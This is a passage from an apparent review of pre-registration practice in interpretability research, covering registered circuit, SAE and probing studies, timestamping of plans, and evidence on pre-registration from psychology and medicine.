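Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Under the strictest controls, Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, and the flip rate fell to an average of 27.1%. It was 27.5% with size left in the statement. The rate varied with size, from 34% to 58% for circuits of up to 2,000 connections, while circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all gave the same statement.

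The evidence is against the possibility that the analyses find a single mechanism and merely describe it differently. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Agreement between two circuits on which examples they got right was also barely above chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Mahale also predicted that discovered circuits would flip about as often as random circuits of the same sizes. This prediction failed. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones flipped less often (27.5% against 42.3%). Over all sizes together, they flipped more often (73.2% against 67.7%), but large random circuits distort this comparison. A random circuit with over 1,000 connections touches every component of the network, so all such circuits get the same statement and look perfectly stable. Without the failed prediction, there would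 have been less reason to look into this, and the combined result could easily have been reported as evidence that discovered circuits are worse than random.

The same problem affected a prediction that passed. It required the statements to differ from each other more than the circuits' behaviour did, by a registered minimum of 10 percentage points. The gap was 33 points, but it was below 10 at six of the ten circuit sizes. Mahale reports both figures.

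The study covers one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160m, with a registered 924-cell grid, had not been run when the paper appeared. The program that turns circuits into statements is also open to dispute. Moving the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed leaves the flip rate between 70% and 77%, and even the coarsest statement, with two possible values, flips in 39.5% of pairs. But these versions all describe a circuit by features such as its location, its size or the part of the input it uses. A statement such as "the model copies the name that occurs only once" might be much more stable, and could be what a regulator wants.

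The flip rate also gives every surviving specification equal weight, whereas real analysts tend to follow conventions. The four metrics yielded circuits at such different rates that one of them accounts for 52% of the claims. Adding defensible options that the software lacks would lower the flip rate if those options mostly gave the most common statement. Their absence therefore doesn't establish Mahale's claim that the result is a lower bound.

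### A ledger with twelve failures

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied how language models with 11.5 million parameters can learn a rule and then lose it during the same training run. One rule was that "she", not "he", should follow "Sue cried because". A model trained on web text got 94% of the test items right by step 925 and almost none by step 3,500, although the training text still contained evidence for the rule. Li and Sreedhar proposed that whether a model keeps a rule depends on how often the training text follows the rule where a competing pattern, here the general preference for "he", would predict something else.

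They registered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable.

| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilot on the amount of training data | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which rules survive on which text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Public models from other laboratories | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Where the boundary of survival lies | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Internal preference for "she" over "he" | 3 | 1 | 2 |
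| Destroying the rule by editing the text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Restoring the rule by adding examples | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Timing of the added examples | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A second rule ("a" or "an") | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New kinds of test sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A prediction was unscoreable if a check registered in advance showed that the measurement or the experiment had gone wrong. In one experiment, the researchers changed 64.5% of the relevant pronouns to weaken the rule. The rule disappeared as predicted, but the edit also damaged unrelated abilities in two of the three runs, so they did not count the success. Without such checks, a researcher can easily scrutinize failures more closely than successes.

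Seven groups of predictions also had a falsifier, a result that the researchers had agreed would count against the whole hypothesis. Two of the seven falsifiers occurred. One was minor and involved a prediction about the internal preference. The prediction assumed that accuracy would end below 50% in every run on web text, but one borderline run ended at 77%.

The other concerned restoring the rule, and it became half of the paper's main finding. Editing the text to contradict the rule destroyed it, as predicted. Li and Sreedhar expected that adding examples to web text would bring it back, but no dose did. A later count found that even at the smallest dose, the added names came with the right pronoun 37 times as often as the wrong one, compared with about 8 times in the children's stories on which the rule survives. The researchers registered an amendment to test whether the examples had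 arrived too late in training. They concentrated the whole dose in the early part of the run, but this also failed to restore the rule. In one run, the model followed the rule while the examples lasted and lost it afterwards.

The two predictions about the boundary of survival also failed. They relied on a program that counted how often the text supported each rule, and a check showed that the program recognised only single-token names, so it found no girls' names in web text. A simpler count fits the results better, but Li and Sreedhar had already seen those results, so they left it to be tested on 18 further training runs that they had completed but not examined.

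The 22 passes out of 34 scored predictions are hard to interpret as a success rate because some predictions were nearly certain to pass once others had failed. For example, one said that adding a very small number of examples would not restore the rule, and nothing else restored it either. The individual results are more useful. One prediction about a public model missed its threshold by 0.008, a result that an author could have called a success if no threshold had been registered.

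### Bars that a model clears automatically

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds for a complete explanation of a small transformer with 104,448 parameters that checks whether brackets match. McCann planned to write a specification of the model's algorithm and compare it with the model.

| What the bar compares | Threshold | Result on the main model |
|---|---|---|
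| Output probabilities (average divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Weights (largest mean squared difference) | below 0.001 | 0 |
| Predicted and measured effects of changing a component (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Predicted and measured losses from removing a component (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

The model failed the first criterion, at 1.74 times the threshold, and McCann reports a near-miss instead of loosening the threshold. The three passes are not evidence about the mechanism, as the paper acknowledges. The original plan was to compile a specification from a hand-written program. The software for that was unavailable, so McCann used the trained model's own weights, with notes on what each part does, and these naturally match the model. McCann also changed the method of predicting component effects, because the planned one had correlated negatively with the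 measurements in three of five models. The new prediction equals the measurement by a mathematical identity. The thresholds stayed the same, but after these changes most of them no longer tested anything. A plan therefore has to fix what is being compared as well as the thresholds.

The bars became real tests when McCann used the main model's specification to predict four other models with the same architecture and task. Three of the four met the output bar. All four failed on weights, and the correlations for component effects were only 0.52 to 0.69. (The paper prints those correlations twice, for the last two bars, but they are a single measurement.)

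McCann found that an SAE trained on one model could not reconstruct another's activations, and did worse than always predicting the mean, even though SAEs trained on the different models had seemed to learn nearly the same dictionaries. After a single rotation of the activations, the SAE worked almost as well as on its own model. The same correction helped on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. The models represent much the same information in different coordinates. Reporting only the matching outputs and dictionaries would have hidden this difference and made the models look interchangeable.

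### Verdicts written before the results

Researchers often have one language model label each SAE latent and another score the label by using it to predict where the latent is active. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that a rule could do well on one such test without seeing the label. Many of the stored test snippets were cut so that the latent's strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models. The stored data lack the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks on negative examples were placed at random instead, the rule's score would drop to 88.0%, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear.

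Chen tested whether existing rankings of latents are wrong, using 49 latents and one scoring model. Chen decided beforehand that harm would mean scores on the stored snippets correlated more strongly with the snippets' layout than with scores on ordinary text that lacked the clue. The correlations were 0.51 with layout and 0.73 with the scores on ordinary text. The registered verdict was "geometry confound present, ranking harm not shown."

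That wording is appropriately cautious, because the test was not very sensitive. Chen later tried the rule on artificial rankings that mixed layout with genuine scores, and it detected harm only once layout had a weight of about 0.6, so it could have missed a smaller distortion. The average score fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on ordinary text, but Chen made that comparison afterwards and says so. The two sets of text also differed in length and composition.

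Writing down the possible conclusions in advance also made it harder to leave out an inconvenient result. After a pilot on 40 neurons, Chen made no firm prediction about whether a commercial model called Jev would beat GPT-4's published scores on 400 neurons, but fixed three possible conclusions. Jev scored higher, with an average correlation of 0.197 against 0.160, and still did when the 40 pilot neurons were excluded. GPT-4 scored higher on a registered follow-up that used rank correlation and a coarser rating scale, and the paper reports that result too.

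### Failures in other studies

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) examines holonomy, a geometric measure of how much a vector has turned after travelling round a closed loop. The researchers expected more holonomy in planes associated with active SAE latents, but found less. Their fixed plan is good evidence that they did not adjust the analysis until something significant appeared.

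*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) also reports effects opposite to those the researchers predicted. They expected the main direction of variation in a model's emotion representations to account for a modestly larger share of the total, but its share fell by about five percentage points.

Registered controls and thresholds have sometimes kept researchers from claiming a positive result. *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026), which studies a model that reasons by applying the same layers repeatedly, withdrew one of its headline findings when registered controls showed that the effect depended on the choice of coordinates. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) classifies a gain of 6.4 percentage points on altered maths problems as "unclear" because the registered threshold was 8.25.

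A failed prediction can also lead to a better theory, if researchers test the new version on new data. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives mathematical results about when separately trained models should have similar representations. Registered tests confirmed the main predictions in the simple models that the mathematics describes, but several of them failed in trained networks that did not meet its assumptions. After the first experiment on networks, Shi and colleagues derived two further results and tested them in a second registered experiment.

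### Who could check the timing

Mahale and Li and Sreedhar kept their plans in their public code repositories as tagged commits (dated snapshots of the files). Readers can see what the plans said and how they changed, but the dates come from the authors' computers. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* goes too far in presenting its version history as a substitute for trusting the author. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of AI agents that modify themselves, more candidly describes its plan as self-asserted until an archive holds a copy.

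Chen intends to release the registration file when the paper is formally published, so readers of the preprint can't yet check even its wording. A late deposit also can't prove when a file was written. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its 16 planning documents on OSF, whose timestamps come from the researchers' own computer.

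*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a study of how language models represent quantities, registered its hypotheses, analysis plans and success criteria on OSF before data collection. Registry records can still leave the order of events unclear. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), a study of models that predict the effects of actions, lists five OSF registrations. OSF dated one of them 7 October, but the registration's activity log shows approval on 10 October, after the researchers had accessed the data.

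Researchers who don't want to publish a plan yet can register its hash, a short code computed from the file. Any edit to the file changes the hash. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of anomaly detection, registered hashes with OSF at four milestones, but only private records show when amendments were made between them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used OpenTimestamps, a service that records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three steps, the blockchain record appeared 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only the researchers' own logs show that the plan came first. Waiting for the record before running each step would have avoided this.

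An outside timestamp proves that a plan existed by a certain time, but not that the results didn't exist yet. This limitation matters more in interpretability research than in medicine, where nobody can run a clinical trial quickly and in secret. The whole experiment in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* takes under 30 minutes per model on one graphics card. There is no sign that its researchers ran it before registering their plan, but no registry could have detected it if they had.

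Some researchers try to limit their own access to the data. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), which studies networks trained on fluid flows, the code for the later studies could open the sealed test data only if the plan was committed and unmodified. This protects against mistakes and temptation, but the researchers controlled both the check and the data. Bugaud's Predict-Intervene-Validate procedure, which generates test data after registration, has the same weakness if one person carries out every step. It would be stronger if another group held the test data or chose the seeds.

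### Pilots, thresholds and changes of plan

The four main studies kept different kinds of records.

| Study | Location of the plan | Seen before the main test | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahale | Own public repository | A six-cell trial run | Append-only file that gives dates and says whether the result was known |
| Li and Sreedhar | Own public repository | Results of earlier stages | Dated amendments to the plan |
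| McCann | Earlier position piece | No pilot described | Explanations throughout the paper |
| Chen | Unreleased file | 40 of the 400 neurons in one test | Outcomes added to the plan, and an appendix on deviations |

A pilot is useful as long as readers know what the researchers learned from it. Mahale's pilot had shown that some metrics would often yield no circuit, and the plan disclosed this before the main run. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* ran into two problems when its plan was first tried on the model. The model scored 50% with the registered prompts, apparently because it favoured an answer for its position, and the researchers had to change the format. They had also planned to choose layers by how well a linear probe fitted the data. But the probe had 4,096 inputs and only 26 data points, so it fitted perfectly at every layer and gave them no basis for choosing.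 Testing the probe on random numbers would have revealed this before registration.

The researchers in all four main studies chose their own thresholds. A threshold fixed in advance can still be too easy to meet, like Mahale's 20%, or part of a test that is too insensitive, like Chen's rule for harm. Reviewers of a registered report could have objected to both before the experiments began. Stating confidence in advance helps a little, because readers can see which results the researchers considered risky. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of failures in model merging, gives a prior confidence for each of its 14 predictions. Seven held, four failed and three had split results.

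Vague wording also leaves researchers room for choice after registration. Li and Sreedhar predicted that unrelated abilities would stay "within noise" in one experiment, but only defined this as a difference of at most 0.05 when they came to score it. They fixed the definition before computing the verdict and logged it, which is about the best anyone can do at that stage.

McCann's record of changes is harder to use. The paper calls a different method of regularisation the project's one deviation from the position piece, but reports elsewhere that the specification, the method of predicting component effects and the number of test samples also differed. All the changes are disclosed, but readers have to compile the list themselves. Two of the changes missing from the stated deviation are the ones that guaranteed three bars would be met.

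*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* compares its registered plan with the finished paper in a table, which marks each registered item as tested as planned, tested differently, reported without a pass or fail, or not reported. The last category is especially useful because a reader who sees only the finished paper has no other way to notice a missing test.

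## Whether pre-registration works and how far it suits exploratory research

The pre-registered interpretability studies of 2026 are too few and too varied to show whether pre-registration makes findings more reliable. Psychologists and medical researchers have used pre-registration for longer, and several groups have compared results with and without it.

### Evidence from psychology and medicine

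In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers with published registered reports. The first hypothesis tested in each paper was at least partly supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Psychologists' hypotheses are unlikely to have been right 96% of the time. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015, 97 of the originals had reported a significant effect, but only 36 of the replications found one. But the timing of the plan is not the only difference between registered reports and ordinary papers. Reviewers can also improve the design, the journal promises to publish whatever the result, and authors may prefer the format when they are unsure of the answer.

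A narrower comparison, which excluded registered reports, matched 193 psychology studies that had a registered plan with 193 studies on similar topics from the same year that had none. The average share of positive results was 69% with registration and 68% without. Effects were somewhat smaller in the registered studies, but chance could explain that. The clearest difference was in sample size, with a median of 216 participants in the registered studies and 116 in the others. However, the researchers counted only results that matched a planned hypothesis in the registered studies, but nearly everything in the results section in the others, which probably lowered the share of positive results in the unregistered group. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites this comparison among the evidence that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results,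 but the comparison did not reliably find either. If its findings are roughly right, the advance review and promise to publish that come with registered reports may do more to bring out negative results than a time-stamped plan alone.

The best-known medical comparison, Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015), examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published later had been registered in advance, and two (8%) found such a benefit.

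Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the trials could have been reported as successes, which is close to the share before 2000. This is the best reason to think that registration caused at least part of the drop.

But registration and date coincide completely in this sample, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of everything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons do not explain the drop. They could not rule out that ordinary care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The outcomes measured also changed. Going by the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier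 trials measured something intermediate, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Intermediate measures are usually easier to improve than survival. The drop remains among trials whose outcome was death or a medical event such as a heart attack (from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21), but these numbers are small.

Researchers who have used pre-registration mostly approve of it. In *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) surveyed 355 researchers, 299 of whom had pre-registered a study. Most reported or expected better projects but more work. People who chose to pre-register are likely to favour it, so this is weak evidence about its effect on research quality.

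### Undisclosed departures from the plan

A plan can only constrain authors if they follow it or admit that they did not. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected every article that earned a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. They set aside 11 of the articles' 38 plans because they could not tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked something basic, such as the statistical analysis.

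They compared the other 27 plans with the published studies. Two studies followed their plans completely, and one disclosed all its changes. The remaining 24 (89%) had at least one departure that the authors did not fully disclose, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or in the rules for excluding data (12 studies).

The 89% figure is a poor measure of cheating, because Claesen and colleagues counted every departure equally, however trivial, and the authors they contacted often had innocent explanations. Some had followed a reviewer's suggestion, and others had thought a step such as removing duplicate internet addresses too routine to mention. But the team also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so an author could appear to follow a plan closely by specifying very little in it.

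Researchers in other fields have found similar problems. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies registered between 2017 and 2020. It found undisclosed departures from the plan in 65% of them, although adherence improved over the period. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (2024), only 28% of the manuscripts either kept to the plan or disclosed every change. In medicine, many trials are not registered at all, even though many major journals made registration a condition of publication in the years after 2001. *Registration of published randomized trials* pooled 938 trials that began enrolling patients after 2005 and found that only 66% were registered.

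So somebody has to compare the plan with the paper. Reviewers are the obvious choice, and Claesen and colleagues recommend that they do it. The comparison could be easier in interpretability than in psychology, because much of a plan can be code, and a reviewer can see which lines changed.

### Research that has no hypothesis yet

Much interpretability research is exploratory. A researcher who trains an SAE and reads the texts that activate its latents has no hypothesis about any particular latent beforehand, and so has nothing to register. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection about NLP, where researchers have observed many effects that no theory explains. One could reasonably argue that these researchers should develop theories before testing them.

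Exploratory work is usually said to need no registration, but it can mislead readers when an author presents the result of a search as a test. Kantamneni and colleagues found the label "living rooms" for a latent by searching, and tested it only by translating sentences into French. They could have registered that test in a few lines, stating which sentences they would translate and what AUC would count as success.

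Some critics reject the division between exploratory and confirmatory work. Rubin (2025) points out that neither statisticians nor philosophers of science have agreed on a formal definition of it. Donkin and Szollosi argue in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that researchers can use existing observations to rigorously test an explanation they thought of after seeing the results, if the explanation has implications beyond what it was invented to explain.

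Their post answers *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, in which the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers defended pre-registration on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. Wagenmakers agrees that it does not matter whether the theory or the data came first, as long as the data played no part in forming the theory. Both sides could therefore accept a test of a proposed circuit against results that another group had already published, if the person proposing the circuit had not drawn on them.

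Wagenmakers disagrees with Donkin and Szollosi about whether people can judge an explanation fairly once they know the data. Wagenmakers thinks hindsight makes any explanation that fits look better than it should. Donkin and Szollosi would rather teach researchers to evaluate arguments, regardless of when someone thought of them. The history of interpretability supports Wagenmakers here, since many researchers found saliency maps convincing even when the maps barely depended on the network.

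A formal definition also isn't necessary in practice. For each claim, an author can state whether they had seen any relevant results when they settled on the test. That is a question of fact, and readers can decide how much weight to give the answer.

### Bad theories and weak baselines

Researchers can pre-register a test of a bad theory. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it, and that pre-registration does not strengthen a weak link. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead researchers to better theories.

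This is largely right, and there are examples in interpretability research. A registered prediction that a probe will beat guessing can come true even on a network with random weights, and Mahale's registered threshold for disagreement between circuit analyses was easy to pass. All the studies Claesen and colleagues checked had a registration badge, so the badge was a poor guide to whether authors had followed their plans.

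Registration may still be needed when the theory is good. BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, replied that even a strong theory leaves open how to construct the outcome variable and what to do about outliers and missing data. In interpretability, the theory that SAE latents correspond to concepts doesn't determine which layer to use, how large a dictionary to train or how long to tune the baseline. *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) reports a more modest defence by the psychologist Daniël Lakens, who argues that registration lets readers judge how severe a test was but does not make it severe. If Mahale had not written down the threshold, readers could not have seen that it was easy to meet.

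Pre-registration can also lock researchers into a faulty plan, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) warns that strict adherence to one may lead to invalid conclusions. In interpretability, the most likely fault is a weak baseline. Hofman and colleagues note that researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with. If Kantamneni and colleagues had registered and used only their initial last-token baseline, they would have reported more than twice as many wins for SAE probes as they found against the better baseline.

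A registered plan would still have let them add the better baseline, but they would have had to report both figures and say which comparison came later. Readers could then consider whom the change helped. Strengthening the baseline after seeing the results is not suspicious when an author claims that a new method works, because it makes the claim harder to support. An author who claims that the method fails has the opposite incentive and could keep improving the baseline until the new method loses. That author should fix the tuning budget for both methods in advance.

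Reviewers of a registered report can ask for a stronger baseline before the experiment is run. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (2025) adds that a theory's supporters and opponents can use the review to agree on the design. Neither side can then easily dismiss the result by attacking assumptions it had accepted.

### Running the experiment first

Registration was designed for slow, expensive experiments. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering an experiment that takes thirty seconds and costs a dollar. An author can run such an experiment, see that it works and only then register it.

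Vaccaro replies that experiments that are easy to run need registration more, because an author can try many versions with little effort and readers will never know. Vaccaro compares them with systematic reviews of medical research, which cover studies that are already published and that anybody can reanalyse. Researchers still widely endorse registering the plan for a review, because the choice of which studies to include can determine its conclusion.

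The ease of running experiments increases the need for a safeguard but also makes a registration's time stamp less informative. Vaccaro's template asks authors to attest that they have not begun collecting data and to disclose their pilot runs, though Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest author can still lie. An author who tried fifteen prompts before registering one has done nothing wrong, but readers should know, because the chosen prompt may be the one that happened to produce the expected pattern.

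Registering an experiment and then repeating it doesn't protect against a false positive if nothing in the experiment has changed. In psychology, a second run needs new participants, so a lucky first result will usually disappear, but a neural network with the same weights, prompts and random seed will give essentially the same result. If 20 useless methods are tested independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant. If the author registers that one and reruns it on the same data, it will succeed again. If the rerun uses fresh, independent data, it has a 5% chance of success, so the chance of a false confirmation from the whole procedure is about 3% (0.64 × 0.05).

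The fresh data do the work in this example. Registration adds a public commitment to use them once and to report what happened.

Vaccaro argues that sharing code is not enough, because the code reproduces only the version of the experiment that the author kept. It doesn't include the prompts, models and settings that the author tried and dropped. Some researchers would say that anyone can rerun an experiment that takes little compute, but few reviewers have the time to search for alternatives themselves.

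### Registering thousands of runs

Vaccaro's proposal applies to experiments in which language models replace human participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas. The researcher has to choose the model, the prompt wording, how random the answers should be, how to treat refusals and much else.

To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions. Vaccaro scored each version on a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. An author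 could therefore report strong anchoring, none or the reverse, depending on which versions they chose.

The demonstration is persuasive about selective reporting but is weaker evidence on how arbitrary the choices are. The strength of anchoring may really differ between models and between questions. If so, some of the spread reflects those differences, and an average over all 2,430 versions would hide them.

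These experiments take so little compute that an author need not register one version and hope it is representative. Vaccaro suggests registering the whole set of versions, together with a rule for combining the results, such as a pooled estimate or the worst case. Mahale's study of circuits followed this approach. Authors who do this report every version, so readers don't have to wonder why they chose one prompt over another.

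The same principle applies to claims that a finding holds across models. Vaccaro argues that testing three models and reporting all three gives much stronger evidence than testing six and reporting the three that worked. Suppose a useless method has an even chance of beating its baseline on any one model, independently of the others. It would win on all three registered models 12.5% of the time (1 in 8), but on at least three of six models 66% of the time (42 in 64).

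Plans for experiments on language models need some details that plans for studies of people don't. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers specify the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the limits on retries and how they will treat refused or malformed answers. If another model grades the answers, they also specify its version and instructions. For company-hosted models, they record the date of access, because the company may change a model without changing its name.

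The plan can adapt to early results if the author writes the rules for adapting it in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher lengthens the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and uses harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%. An interpretability researcher could use such a rule to drop tasks on which every probe scores near 1.0.

The smallest effect that counts and the number of runs are especially important to pre-register, because an author who is free to add runs can make even a trivial difference statistically significant.

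### Confirming on something new

For experiments that need few resources and are easy to repeat, the most useful safeguard is to explore on one model and confirm on models that nobody on the team has examined. The researcher can try anything on the first model, then names the other models in the plan and commits to reporting the results on all of them.

The claim has to be stated in terms that apply to both the original model and the new one. "Head 9 in layer 9 copies names" means nothing in a network with a different layout. Researchers can instead register a procedure for finding name-copying heads and predict what will happen when they disable the heads it finds. A failed prediction on the new model is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the claim may still be true of the original model.

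Testing on a new model also gives less protection against false confirmation if everything else stays the same. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally useless variants of a method on one model, picks the best and tests it on a second model at the 5% level. If the variants' scores on the two models are independent, the chosen variant has a 5% chance of passing. But it may have scored well because it suited the test texts, and using the same texts again would raise its score on the second model too. If this correlates the two sets of scores at 0.5, the chance of a false confirmation rises to about 22%. Changing the tasks along with the model would lower that chance.

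Registering a plan to study a model that does not exist yet would prevent authors from running the experiment first. For example, an author could register a plan with an outside archive in March to test the next open-weight model from a particular company. If the company releases that model in May, the author can't have seen the results before registering. The author has to wait for the release, and the new model may turn out to be unsuitable, so the author should specify in the plan what would rule it out. Authors who train their own small networks could take the random seeds from a public lottery draw held after registration.

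A hidden test set works in a similar way. The author submits predictions but cannot tune the method on the correct answers, because someone else keeps them.

A second team can also make the check blind. One group proposes a mechanism and writes down its predictions for interventions it has not tried. Another group chooses interventions from an agreed list, runs them and publishes how the results compare with the predictions. This stops the first group from picking only the interventions it expects to go well, and readers don't have to trust its account of when it made the predictions.

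Wagenmakers also recommends blinded analysis, a related technique that astrophysicists commonly use. The analyst makes every analysis choice before learning what the data would mean for the hypothesis. In a comparison of probes, a colleague could label the two sets of scores "A" and "B" and reveal which set belongs to the SAE only after the analyst has fixed the exclusions and the statistical test. Wagenmakers also mentions giving the same data to several analysts, which would expose disagreements like those in Mahale's study. All of these methods need extra people, which is a serious burden for the one- and two-person teams behind most of the detailed registered studies in interpretability.

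Labelling each claim as exploratory or confirmatory takes almost no effort and suits every kind of study. A paper on a new circuit might label the circuit and a later explanation of why two prompts failed as exploratory, and the circuit's effect on 500 unseen prompts as confirmatory. The labels are most useful beside each claim, including in the abstract, because a general statement that "parts of this work were pre-registered" leaves readers to guess which parts.

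## Reporting every task in a suite

A long table of scores isn't necessarily a full report, because the author can still decide which tasks go into the table and how to summarise them. A full report needs:

- a list of tasks and metrics that the author fixed before seeing any scores
- the score on every one of them
- baselines that the author tuned as thoroughly as the new method
- the uncertainty of each score
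- a rule for combining the scores, also chosen beforehand
- a reason for every task or metric left out

The aggregation rule, which combines scores across tasks, can by itself determine which method ranks first. Suppose a method beats its baseline by 0.01 AUC on four tasks and loses by 0.10 on a fifth. It wins on 80% of tasks, but its average score is 0.012 lower. Either summary can be appropriate, depending on whether the reader wants to know how often the method helps or how much. An author who has already seen the scores can pick whichever looks better. The choice of tasks to average also matters. Chanin cites earlier work on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, in which averaging over different subsets of the tasks substantially reordered the models.

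### 113 datasets and five baselines

The SAE probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues meets most of these requirements. Its 113 datasets include hard tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Every dataset has at least 100 test examples, and the average is 1,945.

The researchers had collected datasets for other purposes and discarded some of them, so the ID numbers run from 5 to 163 with gaps. Disclosing this is useful, but giving a reason for each discarded dataset would be better, because readers could then rule out that the scores influenced the choice.

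For every dataset, they trained five kinds of baseline on the model's activations: logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on compressed activations, a nearest-neighbour classifier, an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network. They tried ten hyperparameter settings for each. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the k latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They used k = 16 and k = 128, with SAEs of three sizes.

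The researchers worked on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because the baselines did best there, and this choice might weaken the negative result for SAE probes. They also narrowed down the many available SAEs by average test AUC, which gave SAE probes some advantage. SAE probes still lost, so this second choice doesn't weaken the result.

### The quiver of arrows

The study's main test imitates someone who already has the baselines and wants to know whether SAE probes are worth adding. Kantamneni and colleagues call it the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, the steps are:

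1. Train all the baselines and score them on validation data.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
3. Add the SAE probes to the collection and pick again, still by validation AUC.
4. Subtract the test AUC of the old pick from that of the new one.

If B is the set of baselines and S the set of SAE probes, the gain is

gain = AUC_test(best of B ∪ S on validation) − AUC_test(best of B on validation)

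The gain is zero if the choice stays the same. It is negative if an SAE probe does best on the validation data but worse than the baseline on the test data.

The researchers didn't expect SAE probes to help when training data were plentiful and balanced. An SAE loses some of the information in the activations, and an ordinary probe with enough data can find the right direction by itself. They thought SAE probes might do better in difficult conditions, where a ready-made dictionary of concepts could make up for poor data.

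| Conditions | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | Picked for 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Quiver | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 proportions of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Quiver | No meaningful gain at any proportion |
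| Label noise | 11 proportions of flipped labels, from 0 to 50% | Direct | No meaningful gain at any level |
| Covariate shift | Altered test texts for 8 datasets, for example in another language | Direct | Often worse than logistic regression |

The quiver test only works if the validation data resemble the test data. Label noise corrupts the validation labels as well, and covariate shift alters the test texts so that they no longer match the validation texts. In these two settings, the researchers therefore compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

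The average gain was close to zero even though the procedure picked SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets in the harder conditions. SAE probes beat the baselines on some datasets, and the paper includes results for individual datasets, so readers can look for a pattern that the average hides. The researchers also tried eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better in standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant.

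The baselines included five kinds of classifier, while the SAE probes used only one. That is fair if the question is whether SAE probes add anything to a range of existing methods. The direct comparison tests whether latents are a better input for logistic regression than raw activations, and in it raw activations had the higher average in every regime.

### Promising results that disappeared

The study's two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, had wanted SAEs to win. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe several early successes that did not last.

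On some very noisy datasets, SAE probes seemed to beat the baselines when the researchers took the highest test AUC from each group of methods. When they chose by validation AUC instead, they could not reliably predict which method would do better, so the wins were probably luck.

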